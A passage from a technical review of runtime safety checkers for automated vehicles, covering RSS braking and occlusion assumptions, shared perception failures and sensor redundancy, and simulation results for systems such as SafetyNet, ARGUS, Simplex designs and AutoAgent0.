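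Braking ability also varies between vehicles. Koopman and colleagues mention overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres and worn tread on the ego vehicle, and better tyres or upgraded brakes on the car ahead. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but they doubt that this limit holds for every car on public roads. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), Weast explains that RSS deliberately assumes "reasonable and foreseeable" braking. To rule out every rear-end crash, an automated vehicle would always have to keep enough distance for the car ahead to have the best brakes in the world, perhaps those of a race car. Assuming reasonable braking is a sensible design choice, but it leaves some cars outside the guarantee, as the designers know.

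Conditions can also change after braking has begun. A boulder may stop the car ahead far faster than its brakes could, or a lorry may spill its load (slime eels, in the paper's example) across the road. The most extreme case in the paper is a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The car ahead slides down one side and up the other, then slides backwards into the ego vehicle, which has meanwhile slid to the bottom. They collide even though the ego vehicle had kept a long following distance.

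### Many small operating domains

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive, into many "micro" domains. One might cover a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover icy hills. They rejected two easier approaches. Putting probability distributions into the formula would give up much of the benefit of having a proof, and choosing "worst" values that hold only most of the time would hide the problem.

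For each small domain, engineers set strict bounds on factors such as speed, braking and slope. They calculate the largest gap needed anywhere within those bounds, prove that it is sufficient and can then test the worst case on a track. The vehicle switches between domains as conditions change. If it is outside all the ordinary domains, it enters a defensive one, which usually brings it to a stop. A manufacturer could begin with a few broad domains in which the vehicle drives very slowly, perhaps below 20 km/h, and add faster ones over time.

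A separate domain is useful only if it allows a much shorter gap in a common situation and the vehicle can tell when the domain applies. Grip is hard to observe, and Koopman and colleagues suggest the vehicle might have to test its brakes from time to time. The vehicle could also act on expectations, such as by preparing for ice before it reaches a bridge when the temperature is near freezing, or by slowing right down when a ball rolls into the street because a child might follow.

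The uncertainty is now in the choice of domain. Each proof holds if the real conditions lie within the active domain's bounds, which is a matter of probability. Koopman and colleagues concede that this might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that uncertainty about the domain is easier to work with. They have a point, since engineers can record how often a vehicle chooses the wrong domain and improve the choice without redoing the proofs. But the crash rate then depends on a statistical estimate that no proof covers, and Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between domains to later work.

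Switching to the icy domain also takes time, even if the ego vehicle recognises the change in grip at once. When it is 40.5 metres behind another car at 25 m/s and its grip falls to 0.3 g, the required gap is 100 metres. If it slows to 20 m/s while the other car keeps its speed, the required gap falls to 57 metres. The ego vehicle needs about four seconds to slow down and open that gap, and it has no guarantee until then. To keep the guarantee, it would have had to choose the icy domain before reaching the ice.

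### Pedestrians who may be hidden

A checker may also have to allow for people whom no sensor can see. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem et al., 2023) examines a car passing parked vehicles from behind which a child could step out. According to Mobileye's documentation, the car is not responsible for hitting such a pedestrian if it stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian becomes visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the pedestrian's.

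The second condition is strict. A car that brakes evenly to a standstill averages half its initial speed. If the pedestrian walks at 1.6 m/s, the car can be travelling at no more than 3.2 m/s, or 11.5 km/h, when the pedestrian appears, and any response time lowers this limit further. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that RSS may require speeds below 10 km/h near hidden areas even when nobody is there. Yet the same documentation also covers a pedestrian running out as fast as is humanly possible. Cars would then have to stay below 1 m/s even five metres away from the parked vehicles, which the documentation rejects as "too defensive". Graubohm and colleagues find the explanations contradictory and add that the RSS publications do not disclose the assumptions behind the two conditions or how Mobileye assesses the remaining risk.

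More generally, they object that RSS is mainly a way to exclude responsibility, whereas a safety case has to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. The condition on average speed illustrates the difference. If a child runs out at 4 m/s instead of walking out at 1.6 m/s, the car may average up to 4 m/s and still be free of responsibility. The permitted speed rises with the child's speed, even though a faster car puts the child in more danger. Hasuo illustrates the same logic with the example of a collision caused by a comet, for which the vehicle is not held responsible. Unlike comets, children running out from between parked cars are an everyday hazard that a car's design has to account for.

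Graubohm and colleagues therefore calculated a speed from which the vehicle could still stop in time. With a reaction time t, a deceleration c and a distance s to the point where the pedestrian would enter the vehicle's path, the speed must stay below

√(t²c² + 2cs) − tc

The calculation uses a reaction time of one second, a deceleration of 6.5 m/s² and a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s. The vehicle's speed limit is then 10.9 m/s (39 km/h) at a distance of 20 metres, 3.9 m/s at 5 metres and 0.9 m/s at 1 metre. The limit no longer applies once the vehicle is too close for the pedestrian to get in front of it.

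A simulated vehicle drove down a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, passing three large recreational vehicles with 32.5 centimetres to spare. Without any allowance for hidden pedestrians, the trip took 16.8 seconds. Under the calculated speed limit it took 29.1 seconds, and that limit fell as low as 0.46 m/s. With black ice, slow reactions and sprinting pedestrians, the trip took 76 seconds and the lowest limit was 0.0064 m/s, or about 23 metres per hour.

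Even the middle case leaves risks. On a winter road the vehicle may brake at less than 1 m/s², children run or ride bicycles, and someone may climb out of a parked car. Graubohm and colleagues chose a particularly hard case, and a vehicle can do better with more sideways room or with wide-angle sensors at its front corners. Some planning methods also adjust speed to the risk in the hidden area, as in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Someone still has to decide which pedestrians the vehicle will allow for, and Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide this alone.

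The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles already allow for some of these collisions. When a pedestrian emerges from a hidden area, the rules require the vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Graubohm and colleagues think even this is sometimes physically impossible. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h with a reaction time of one second covers 8.3 metres before it begins to brake. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the vehicle hits them at 30 km/h.

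### When the planner and the checker miss the same object

All these calculations assume that the checker receives every object the sensors can see. If the perception software misses one, the planning side assumes that an unsafe state is safe, as *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes it. A checker that reads the same object list makes the same assumption.

Good control logic does not make up for perception errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports a simulation in which the same controllers drove 54 scenarios, first with exact data from the simulator and then with a learned perception module. All 54 ended safely with the exact data, but only 9 did with the perception module. In the other 45, the vehicle hit the car in front or left its lane. When a further module corrected the perception output, 33 of those 45 ended safely. In the remaining 12, the perception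 errors were outside the range assumed in the correction module's safety theorem.

A checker can miss many more dangerous trajectories when it uses the same object list as the planner. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any real vehicle. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the checker independently misses one such error in 1,000. A dangerous trajectory then gets through once in a million hours. Now suppose that 5% of the planner's errors occur because an object is missing from the shared list. The checker misses all of these, so they alone get through once in 20,000 hours (0.05 × 0.001 per hour). With the independent misses added, the rate is about 50 times higher than before.

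A better checker barely changes this result. Even if it caught every error except the shared ones, dangerous trajectories would still get through once in 20,000 hours. But a poor checker that missed a tenth of the non-shared errors would let through nearly twice as many of them as shared errors. This helps to explain why *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, failures of the driving policy, including its safety monitors, account for most of the accident risk because the chosen parameters make perception failures rare.

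To address shared errors, Weast proposes building two separate sensing systems, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar, each good enough to drive on alone. If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times Weast's target of 10 million hours. Weast also points out that only some sensing failures matter, since missing an object 50 metres off the road does not change how the vehicle should drive.

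The figure of 100 million hours holds only if the two systems fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives that if each system fails with a small probability p and their failures have a correlation r, both fail with a probability of about rp + p². For Weast's two systems, a correlation of only 0.01 reduces the 100 million hours to about one million, and a correlation of 0.05 reduces them to about 200,000, which is far short of the target.

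Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 for pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Training the two networks on different data lowered the correlation somewhat, while giving them different architectures made almost no difference. These numbers do not apply to a camera and a lidar, because the tasks were simple and both networks saw the same image. Gottschalk and colleagues also point out that showing a correlation is low enough takes about as much test data as testing the whole system directly, which holds for a camera and a lidar too.

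*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera-only detector with a lidar-only detector on real sensor data from the same road scenes. Within 10 metres of the vehicle, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 2.9% of objects, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. These are research detectors' miss rates on single objects, many of them irrelevant to the vehicle's path, so they are weak evidence of the rate of dangerous failures per hour. But they show that two different kinds of sensor can miss the same objects more often than by chance.

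Some of the causes are known. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which draws on BMW's Personal Pilot L3 system, notes that radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list rain, snow and fog, which scatter light, as well as miscalibration and unsynchronized sensor clocks. They also put combined faults in a separate category because earlier work had mostly treated faults one at a time.

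Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the checker its own perception, as Bansal and colleagues do with a separate lidar-based obstacle detector. The BMW system runs a separate safety check on each sensor channel and switches to a fallback trajectory if two or more constraints are violated. According to the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, using different sensor principles can often minimise the influence of common causes but cannot eliminate it.

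*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a shared failure of sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the decision to permit a movement and the assumptions behind the fallback manoeuvre. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the vehicle needs to stop. The checker therefore tends to reject a trajectory late, when the fallback manoeuvre needs more room.

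## Simulation tests of a checker on one vehicle

Each calculation above follows a single situation with chosen numbers. To measure how often a checker helps, researchers run a planner through thousands of traffic scenes in a closed-loop simulation, where the vehicle's actions change what happens next. They can run the same scenes with and without the checker, and nobody gets hurt when it fails.

### SafetyNet and its road test

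Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, describe an early case of a learned planner that drove on busy city streets under a checker. They worked at Woven Planet, Toyota's self-driving company, and recorded 380 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. They used 300 hours to train a neural network to imitate the human drivers and kept 80 for testing. Each trajectory from the network has to pass three groups of checks:

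- Physical limits. Acceleration, curvature and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) must stay within bounds that the team took from vehicle tests and mostly tightened for comfort.
- Traffic rules. The vehicle must not run a stop sign or a red light, take someone else's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- Collisions. The vehicle must not overlap the predicted position of any other road user, and it must keep a sufficient distance and time gap.

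If a trajectory fails, the system generates a set of simple alternatives that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some hold a distance to the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The system runs the same checks on these and, of those that pass, drives the one closest to the network's proposal, so a small error leads to a small correction instead of a full stop.

The collision check uses a forecast of what other road users will do, whereas RSS and the IVEX prototype assume worst-case behavior within fixed limits. A forecast lets the vehicle accept more trajectories in dense traffic, but the check's reliability then depends on the forecast's accuracy.

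The team replayed the test recordings in simulation as 25-second scenes. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could brake to avoid the vehicle. The team counted a collision whenever the vehicle came within 5 centimetres of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road, so the count includes near misses with a kerb. A close call was a gap under 25 centimetres, a time to collision under 1.5 seconds, or a following gap under one second.

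Per 1,000 simulated miles, collisions fell from 91.5 without the checker to 4.6 with it, a drop of 95%. Close calls fell from 74.5 to 45.0, and uncomfortable braking from 312.8 to 24.2. Passive driving, in which the vehicle was behind the recorded human driver and at least 5 m/s slower, rose from 213.9 to 277.0. The collision count stayed close to zero even when the network had trained on only a few hours of driving. A simple rule can catch many of the planner's errors, such as cutting corners and treating buses as if they were the size of cars.

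The system had 4.6 collisions per 1,000 simulated miles, or about one every 217 miles, although Vitelli and colleagues say that it offers "safety and legality guarantees". In one failure they describe, the last trajectory that the checker had accepted brought the vehicle close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. At the same moment, an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not keep a comfortable distance from it. The checker had no rule about closeness to lane lines, and it did not fully allow for errors in the forecast. Engineers could quickly add the missing rule, but the forecast would remain unreliable whatever rules they added.

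The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The vehicle merged, yielded to pedestrians and edged around parked cars. It spent about 7.9% of the driving time, or nearly five minutes in every hour, on fallback trajectories, so the fallback was a regular part of the driving. The paper doesn't report how many collisions or safety-driver interventions occurred. If the simulated rates carried over to the street, 150 miles would produce about 14 "collisions" without the checker and 0.7 with it. A drive of that length without a collision would be good evidence that the checker helps, but it could easily happen with a system that has a collision every 217 miles. Showing that the system is safe would take far more driving.

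### The same method in a second simulator

A year later, another Woven Planet team got much weaker results from the same idea. In *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan*, Pini, Perone and colleagues (2022) wrote their own version of the planner and checker because they did not have the original code, and simulated about 580 miles. With the checker, contacts fell 41%, from 71 to 42 per 1,000 miles. That is roughly 41 contacts without the checker and 24 with it, and the confidence intervals overlap. Uncomfortable braking, which had fallen sharply in the original test, rose from 45 to 284, and passive driving rose from 85 to 737.

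Pini and colleagues were presenting a rival method, which picks the safest of ten learned trajectories, so they had less reason to tune the older one. The two teams' counts also differed, because Vitelli's team included closeness to the edge of the road, while Pini's team counted only other road users and obstacles. Leaving the drivable surface was one of the main reasons for a fallback in the original test, so part of the 95% may be kerb errors, which are easy to catch with a good map. Nobody outside the company can check these explanations, because the data and the simulator are proprietary.

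### Checks that rely on the planner's own map

Both Woven Planet simulators supplied the road layout and the list of objects directly. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) tested a planner that has to work these out from camera images. The tests used 3,625 five-second scenes that a simulator had reconstructed from real drives, and added four simple safeguards to the planner. One replaced any trajectory that left the road on the planner's own map. The other three held a stationary car in place, released it once the vehicle in front had moved off, and stopped a moving car behind a vehicle or a crossing road user.

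The number of scenes with an at-fault collision or an exit from the road fell only from 103 to 90. In most failures, the car crossed the road edge by a few decimetres where the planner's map still showed road. The road safeguard acted in just 27 of 113 such exits. In the others, it detected no violation because it used the same faulty map as the planner, which is the shared error described in the previous section.

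The same safeguards did much better on 1,000 hidden scenes that the organisers of a driving contest used for scoring, where the average distance between at-fault incidents rose from 0.83 to 1.96 kilometres. A checker's benefit evidently depends a lot on the scenes. On the original 3,625 scenes, Shu and colleagues made more progress by changing the planner. They used accurate maps to train a second trajectory network to keep a margin from the road edge, and the number of failed scenes fell to 45 in the full system.

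### Searching for collisions

Recorded drives contain few dangerous coincidences. In adaptive stress testing, engineers use a program to look for them. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The program uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. It controls everything except the car. At each time step it chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how much error to add to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The scoring works as follows:

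- Each step costs a penalty, which is larger the less likely the chosen action is.
- A collision ends the run at no further cost.
- A run that ends without a collision costs 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between the car and the pedestrian.

The best score therefore goes to the most likely sequence of events that ends in a collision.

The car had no checker. It followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's speed according to the gap in front of it. Corso's team used RSS only to class the car's behaviour at each time step as proper or improper.

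In one run, the car and the pedestrian were too close sideways from the start but far enough apart lengthwise, so RSS required no response from the car until the pedestrian was near. The car then braked hard, but the pedestrian still struck its front corner. The car's behaviour was proper under RSS at every time step, so a checker enforcing RSS with the same settings would have had nothing to correct. In another run, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. The car satisfied the rules because it was not moving sideways.

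Corso and colleagues found that most of the collisions from the basic search were not the car's fault. They judged that engineers learn little from crashes the car could not have avoided, so they changed the scoring to reward only collisions that followed improper behaviour. The search then found more useful failures, such as a car that did not stop for a pedestrian because of errors in its measurements. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises most such searches for still mixing avoidable and unavoidable collisions.

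That is the right priority for improving a car, but the discarded collisions matter for judging whether the rules guarantee safety, because in those the car hit a person despite obeying the rules.

A search can also miss whole types of failure. In a second experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians, the basic search found 25 failures, and in every one a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. When the researchers rewarded the search for variety, it again found 25 failures, of which 15 were of this type. In four others the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed too closely.

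A single collision disproves a claim that the rules prevent all collisions, at least within the simulation. It can't be used to estimate how often collisions would happen on real roads, because the researchers chose the range of accelerations and measurement errors, and few real pedestrians walk into a stationary car.

### ARGUS

The checkers so far mostly slow the vehicle down or keep it in its lane. ARGUS can also steer around an obstacle and rescue a vehicle that has got stuck. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built it at Fudan University for end-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor data directly into a trajectory. It works in a cycle:

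1. A monitor extrapolates the movement of the ego vehicle and its surroundings over the next three seconds. It assumes that other vehicles keep their present acceleration and steering, and that pedestrians keep their speed and direction. To allow for errors, it enlarges the outlines of other vehicles to as much as twice their size.
2. The monitor looks for three hazards: a collision that is not receding into the future, a stop sign or red light that the vehicle is about to ignore, and a standstill for no valid reason.
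3. ARGUS takes control once enough recent checks have flagged a hazard, for example four of the last five.
4. A simple driving program plots a path around stationary obstacles. It sets the speed with the IDM, treating anyone on a collision course as though they were the vehicle ahead.
5. The original system gets control back after a run of checks without a hazard, 20 in the main setting.

The team tested three end-to-end systems, called TCP, UniAD and VAD, in the open-source simulator CARLA. Each drove 220 short routes with 44 types of hazard. In one set of runs ARGUS had to rely on camera images, and in another it received exact data from the simulator. These are the results, with success meaning that the vehicle finished the route in time and without any violation:

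| Driving system | Success alone | Success with ARGUS | Success with ARGUS and exact data | Collisions per km alone | Collisions per km with ARGUS | Collisions per km with ARGUS and exact data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 15% | 33% | 39% | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 14% | 40% | 52% | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 17% | 39% | 45% | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

ARGUS more than doubled the success rates and halved the collisions. When the vehicles had to rely on cameras, they still failed on most routes and had four to five collisions per kilometre. On 20 longer and harder routes, no system succeeded, with or without ARGUS, and the best combination covered less than 12% of the distance on average.

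The columns with exact data matter most for guarantees because they exclude perception errors. Wang and colleagues argue that, given accurate perception and dynamics, the monitor detects every hazard in its defined set and the driving program never runs into a vehicle ahead. Yet about four collisions per kilometre remained with exact data. Some of them must involve movements that the monitor extrapolated wrongly, or types of collision that the argument does not cover. For example, the monitor assumes constant steering, so it would wrongly extrapolate the path of a driver who starts to turn half a second after the check.

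The results would be worse on a real road for two reasons. The team set the braking value in the IDM to 20 m/s², more than twice what dry asphalt allows. With camera images, each check also took about 365 milliseconds on their hardware, so four checks in a row take about 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s covers 22 metres.

The monitor's recall was 94% with camera images, so it rarely missed a violation altogether. However, the researchers counted a takeover as correct if it came at any time in the three seconds before a violation, so some of the takeovers counted as correct may have come too late to prevent the violation. More than a third of the takeovers were unnecessary.

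Making the monitor more cautious did not help. In a sample of ten routes with UniAD, six succeeded with the standard outlines. With the outlines enlarged further, the monitor still caught every hazard but raised more false alarms, and only two routes succeeded. With no enlargement, the monitor missed a third of the hazards, and four routes succeeded. Ten routes are too few for precise figures, but the result fits the earlier calculations, in which wide safety margins left the vehicle hardly able to drive. In all these tests ARGUS controlled one vehicle, and traffic with several automated vehicles raises further problems.

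### Comparing stated reasoning with the trajectory

A trajectory can be drivable and free of predicted collisions but still be a mistake. For example, the planner might turn left into a kerb instead of making the intended lane change. Some recent planners produce a short written explanation with each trajectory, which a checker can compare with the trajectory itself. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA.

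In an initial manual review, a third of the explanations were judged unreliable. Most of these cited something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane. Only 16 of the 42 explanations of lane changes were reliable. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory that came with them. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

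Yu and colleagues then automated the comparison by giving an AI model the explanation, the trajectory and the trajectory's position relative to the lane. The lane matters because following a bend can look like a sideways manoeuvre. In one scene, the planner's explanation described a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved to the right. The car did move left within its lane.

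With the best of four AI models as judge, the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple geometric monitor, based on a two-second following distance, flagged four of the nine and raised 33 false alarms. This suggests that the explanations contain information that the geometric monitor does not capture. But the comparison is weak because it rests on nine cases and the two-second rule is far simpler than a full checker. The simulator did not supply the data on traffic lights and physical boundaries that a system like ARGUS needs.

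The method has no basis for judging a trajectory when the explanation is wrong. If a planner describes a gap that isn't there and then drives into it, its trajectory is still consistent with its explanation. Of the 17 unsafe trajectories among all 150 pairs, eight had unreliable explanations and were excluded from the monitor's test.

Speed is also a problem. The planner can produce ten trajectories per second, but one of the AI judges took nearly four seconds per comparison and another took 30. Only a specialised decision model came close to the planner's speed, and it raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe trajectories. The researchers ran the monitor on recorded data and never let it intervene in the driving, so nobody yet knows whether its alarms would prevent crashes.

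### Simulated traffic and real traffic

None of these collision rates predicts how often a vehicle would crash on real roads. The short ARGUS routes consist of staged hazards, so a rate of four collisions per kilometre does not apply to an ordinary commute. SafetyNet's scenes came from everyday driving, but its simulated collisions do not correspond directly to real crashes either. When Pini's team replayed the recorded human drives in a simplified simulator, it registered close to 100 safety events per 1,000 miles. The perception system had placed some vehicles slightly wrongly, so their outlines overlapped although the real vehicles never touched.

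*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. A simulator that is too benign gives false confidence, and one with unrealistic faults gives false alarms. In experiments, only some of the failures found in simulation also occurred on physical vehicles, and different simulators gave different results for the same system. Only 61 of the 235 studies used measures from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator, does not claim that its results transfer directly to the road.

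The behaviour of other road users is especially hard to simulate accurately. The simplest method is to replay recorded traffic, which cannot react to the ego vehicle. In Shu's tests, a replayed car drove into the back of the stationary ego vehicle in 76 scenes, where a real driver would usually have stopped. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared replayed traffic with traffic that responds in *AETHER*, and found that replay inflates the total number of collisions but undercounts those the tested vehicle causes.

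Simulated traffic that responds to the vehicle can instead understate risk. In the SafetyNet simulation, other road users braked to avoid the vehicle but never left their recorded paths. This makes a fallback manoeuvre with sudden braking look safer than it is, because the simulated driver behind is never distracted. Many simulators use the IDM for other drivers, and *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces it with learned driver models whose behaviour is more realistic and varied.

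## Simulation tests of what happens after a trajectory is rejected

After a checker rejects a bad trajectory, the vehicle is still moving and needs a safe alternative. That alternative must exist, the software must find it in time, and it must leave the vehicle somewhere acceptable. SafetyNet's alternatives kept the car in its lane but made its driving more passive. Many other designs only brake, which makes them easier to verify but can leave the vehicle stranded.

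### A lidar detector that can only brake

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the predecessor of Synergistic Simplex. This earlier system handles one error, where the planner's perception software misses an object altogether. Baidu's Apollo software drives the car, while a simpler program without a neural network looks for obstacles in the lidar data. The safety layer brakes if that program finds an object that Apollo has missed and the car could hit it within its stopping time.

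The program only separates the ground from everything else, without identifying objects. The lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams at fixed angles. On a flat road, the points where neighbouring beams land form a level line. Where the beams strike an upright surface, the line turns upwards, and the program reports an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. If two neighbouring beams hit the same upright surface, the slope must change by at least 45 degrees at one of the two points, so the program cannot miss it.

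The beams spread out with distance, so a low object far away may catch only one of them or none. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) turns this geometry into a simple condition. The program always detects an object of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the smallest height that the program is certain to detect stays below half a metre out to 75 metres.

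The condition also gives a maximum safe speed, using the same formula as Graubohm and colleagues' limit for hidden pedestrians but with the distance at which detection is certain, minus a small margin. The simulated car braked at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. The maximum safe speed was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which implies that detection was certain only within about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The delay was optimistic, because the safety layer's computing alone took almost 0.05 seconds in the worst case, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

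The guarantee also requires the laser light to return to the lidar sensor. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze reduces a lidar's range to a tenth of normal and dense fog to a hundredth. With a range of 10 metres, the simulated car could drive safely only up to about 12 m/s.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes, in which 7,565 labelled objects posed a risk of collision. In an automatic comparison, the detector appeared to have missed 163 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and found that the labels were inaccurate in 153 cases and that the detector had split one vehicle into two objects in the other 10. They concluded that the detector had missed none of the objects.

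In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle, starting at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 metres away. In a third of the runs, the obstacle was hidden from Apollo's output, leaving the safety layer to react. When the car started below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as with immediate braking. Collisions were still unavoidable in some of these runs, since a car that starts at 15 m/s only 10 metres from an obstacle cannot stop in time. Above the limit, the safety layer did worse than immediate braking. The car never got past the hidden obstacle, because the safety layer cannot steer around it.

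The safety layer also does nothing about objects that Apollo has detected. If a deer jumps into the road and Apollo fails to detect it, the safety layer brakes. Once Apollo detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare the two.

### Braking less often

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for an object safely off to the side. In Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the lane boundaries that the learned driving system detects. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane that the learned system missed. For an obstacle in the next lane, it only releases the accelerator, and it does not respond to obstacles beyond that lane.

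The tests used the CARLA simulator and a learned driver called TransFuser++, in clear weather and without other traffic, with ten runs per setting. With an undetected obstacle in the lane, the learned driver crashed every time. This was almost unavoidable, because the researchers produced the fault by replaying its commands from an empty road. The two protected versions never crashed, but they never finished the route either, partly because the test ended a run once the car had braked to a standstill.

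With the obstacle just beside the lane, no version crashed, and the unprotected driver finished every run in about 10.5 seconds. The older design, Perception Simplex, finished 10% of its runs, and the newer one, Synergistic Simplex, finished 70%. Each took about 15 seconds when it finished. Nothing was in the car's way, so needless interventions caused the unfinished runs and the extra time.

Ten runs without a crash are weak evidence of safety, because a system that crashed in a quarter of such runs would still complete ten in a row without crashing about one time in 18. The safety case for the design therefore depends on its proof.

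TransFuser++ cannot accept the violated constraints that Synergistic Simplex sends back to a planner, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan. With an undetected obstacle in the lane, the car finished 29 of 39 runs (74%). Replanning worked when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety layer brakes. The researchers have not yet tested replanning and the use of lane boundaries together in one vehicle.

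The tests and the guarantee assume that every sensor works and every obstacle is stationary. The guarantee also extends to objects moving away from the car, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that it suits highways with separate carriageways. But the 64 km/h limit in the earlier simulations is far below normal highway speed, and raising it would require a better lidar. The guarantee does not cover pedestrians crossing the road or oncoming vehicles.

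The tests also assume correct lane detection. TransFuser++ uses one network to detect both lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so a single bad image could cause errors in both. The safety layer might then place a real obstacle outside the lane and fail to brake. The researchers calculate that when both detections fail, Synergistic Simplex is no riskier than having no safety layer, but it can be riskier than Perception Simplex.

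### Driving around the obstacle

With more alternatives to choose from, a vehicle can get moving again. *AutoAgent0* (2026), from a team at UCLA and three other American universities, describes a safety layer with 15 stored manoeuvres. They include braking, creeping forward, reversing, passing an obstacle on either side and making a three-point turn. The layer works as follows:

1. A separate detector lists the surrounding objects.
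2. A rule-based checker scores the planner's trajectories. If at least one passes, the vehicle drives the best of them.
3. If none passes, an AI model that can interpret images looks at the front camera's view and chooses a stored manoeuvre. In the main tests this was Claude Opus 5.
4. A program generates versions of the manoeuvre with different speeds and sideways shifts, and the checker scores them.
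5. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again, with at most three attempts. If nothing passes, the vehicle brakes.

A trajectory scores zero if the checker predicts a collision within a short period, usually 1.5 seconds for vehicles and 3 seconds for pedestrians. It also scores zero if it ends off the road. Otherwise the score is

(5T + 5P + 2K) / 12

T is 1 if the time to collision is long enough and 0 otherwise. P measures progress along the route, from 0 to 1. K is 1 if the trajectory ends near the centre of a lane and 0 otherwise. The score is halved if the trajectory ends on the hard shoulder. A trajectory needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass. One with too short a time to collision with another vehicle can therefore still pass, with a score of up to 0.58, if it makes good progress. If the time to collision with a pedestrian is too short, the trajectory is always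 rejected.

The last-resort braking does not have to pass this test, and the team acknowledges that it lacks the assurance of a checked trajectory. Every design needs a last resort. The team assumes that its own is safe, whereas some formal methods prove in advance that the last resort is safe.

The team added the parts of the system one at a time to a learned planner and drove the 200 routes of the Fail2Drive benchmark, half of which contain unfamiliar hazards:

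| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the checker and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With the recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with exact scene data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checker prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because many of the vehicles that no longer crashed got stuck instead. The recovery manoeuvres solved much of that problem but nearly tripled the number of collisions, because driving around an obstacle is riskier than staying still. Even with exact scene data, there was about one collision every nine routes.

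Having more manoeuvres did not help without a good way to choose between them. When the system picked one at random, 73% of routes succeeded, slightly fewer than with braking alone, and there were four times as many collisions.

Making the checker stricter reduced collisions but caused more routes to run out of time. On a sample of 34 routes, the normal pass mark led to 0.059 collisions per route and two timeouts. A stricter pass mark of 0.84 led to no collisions but 12 timeouts. On a second benchmark, with photorealistic scenes, the full system raised the same planner's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the share of driving that met the comfort limits fell from 93.4% to 76.0%.

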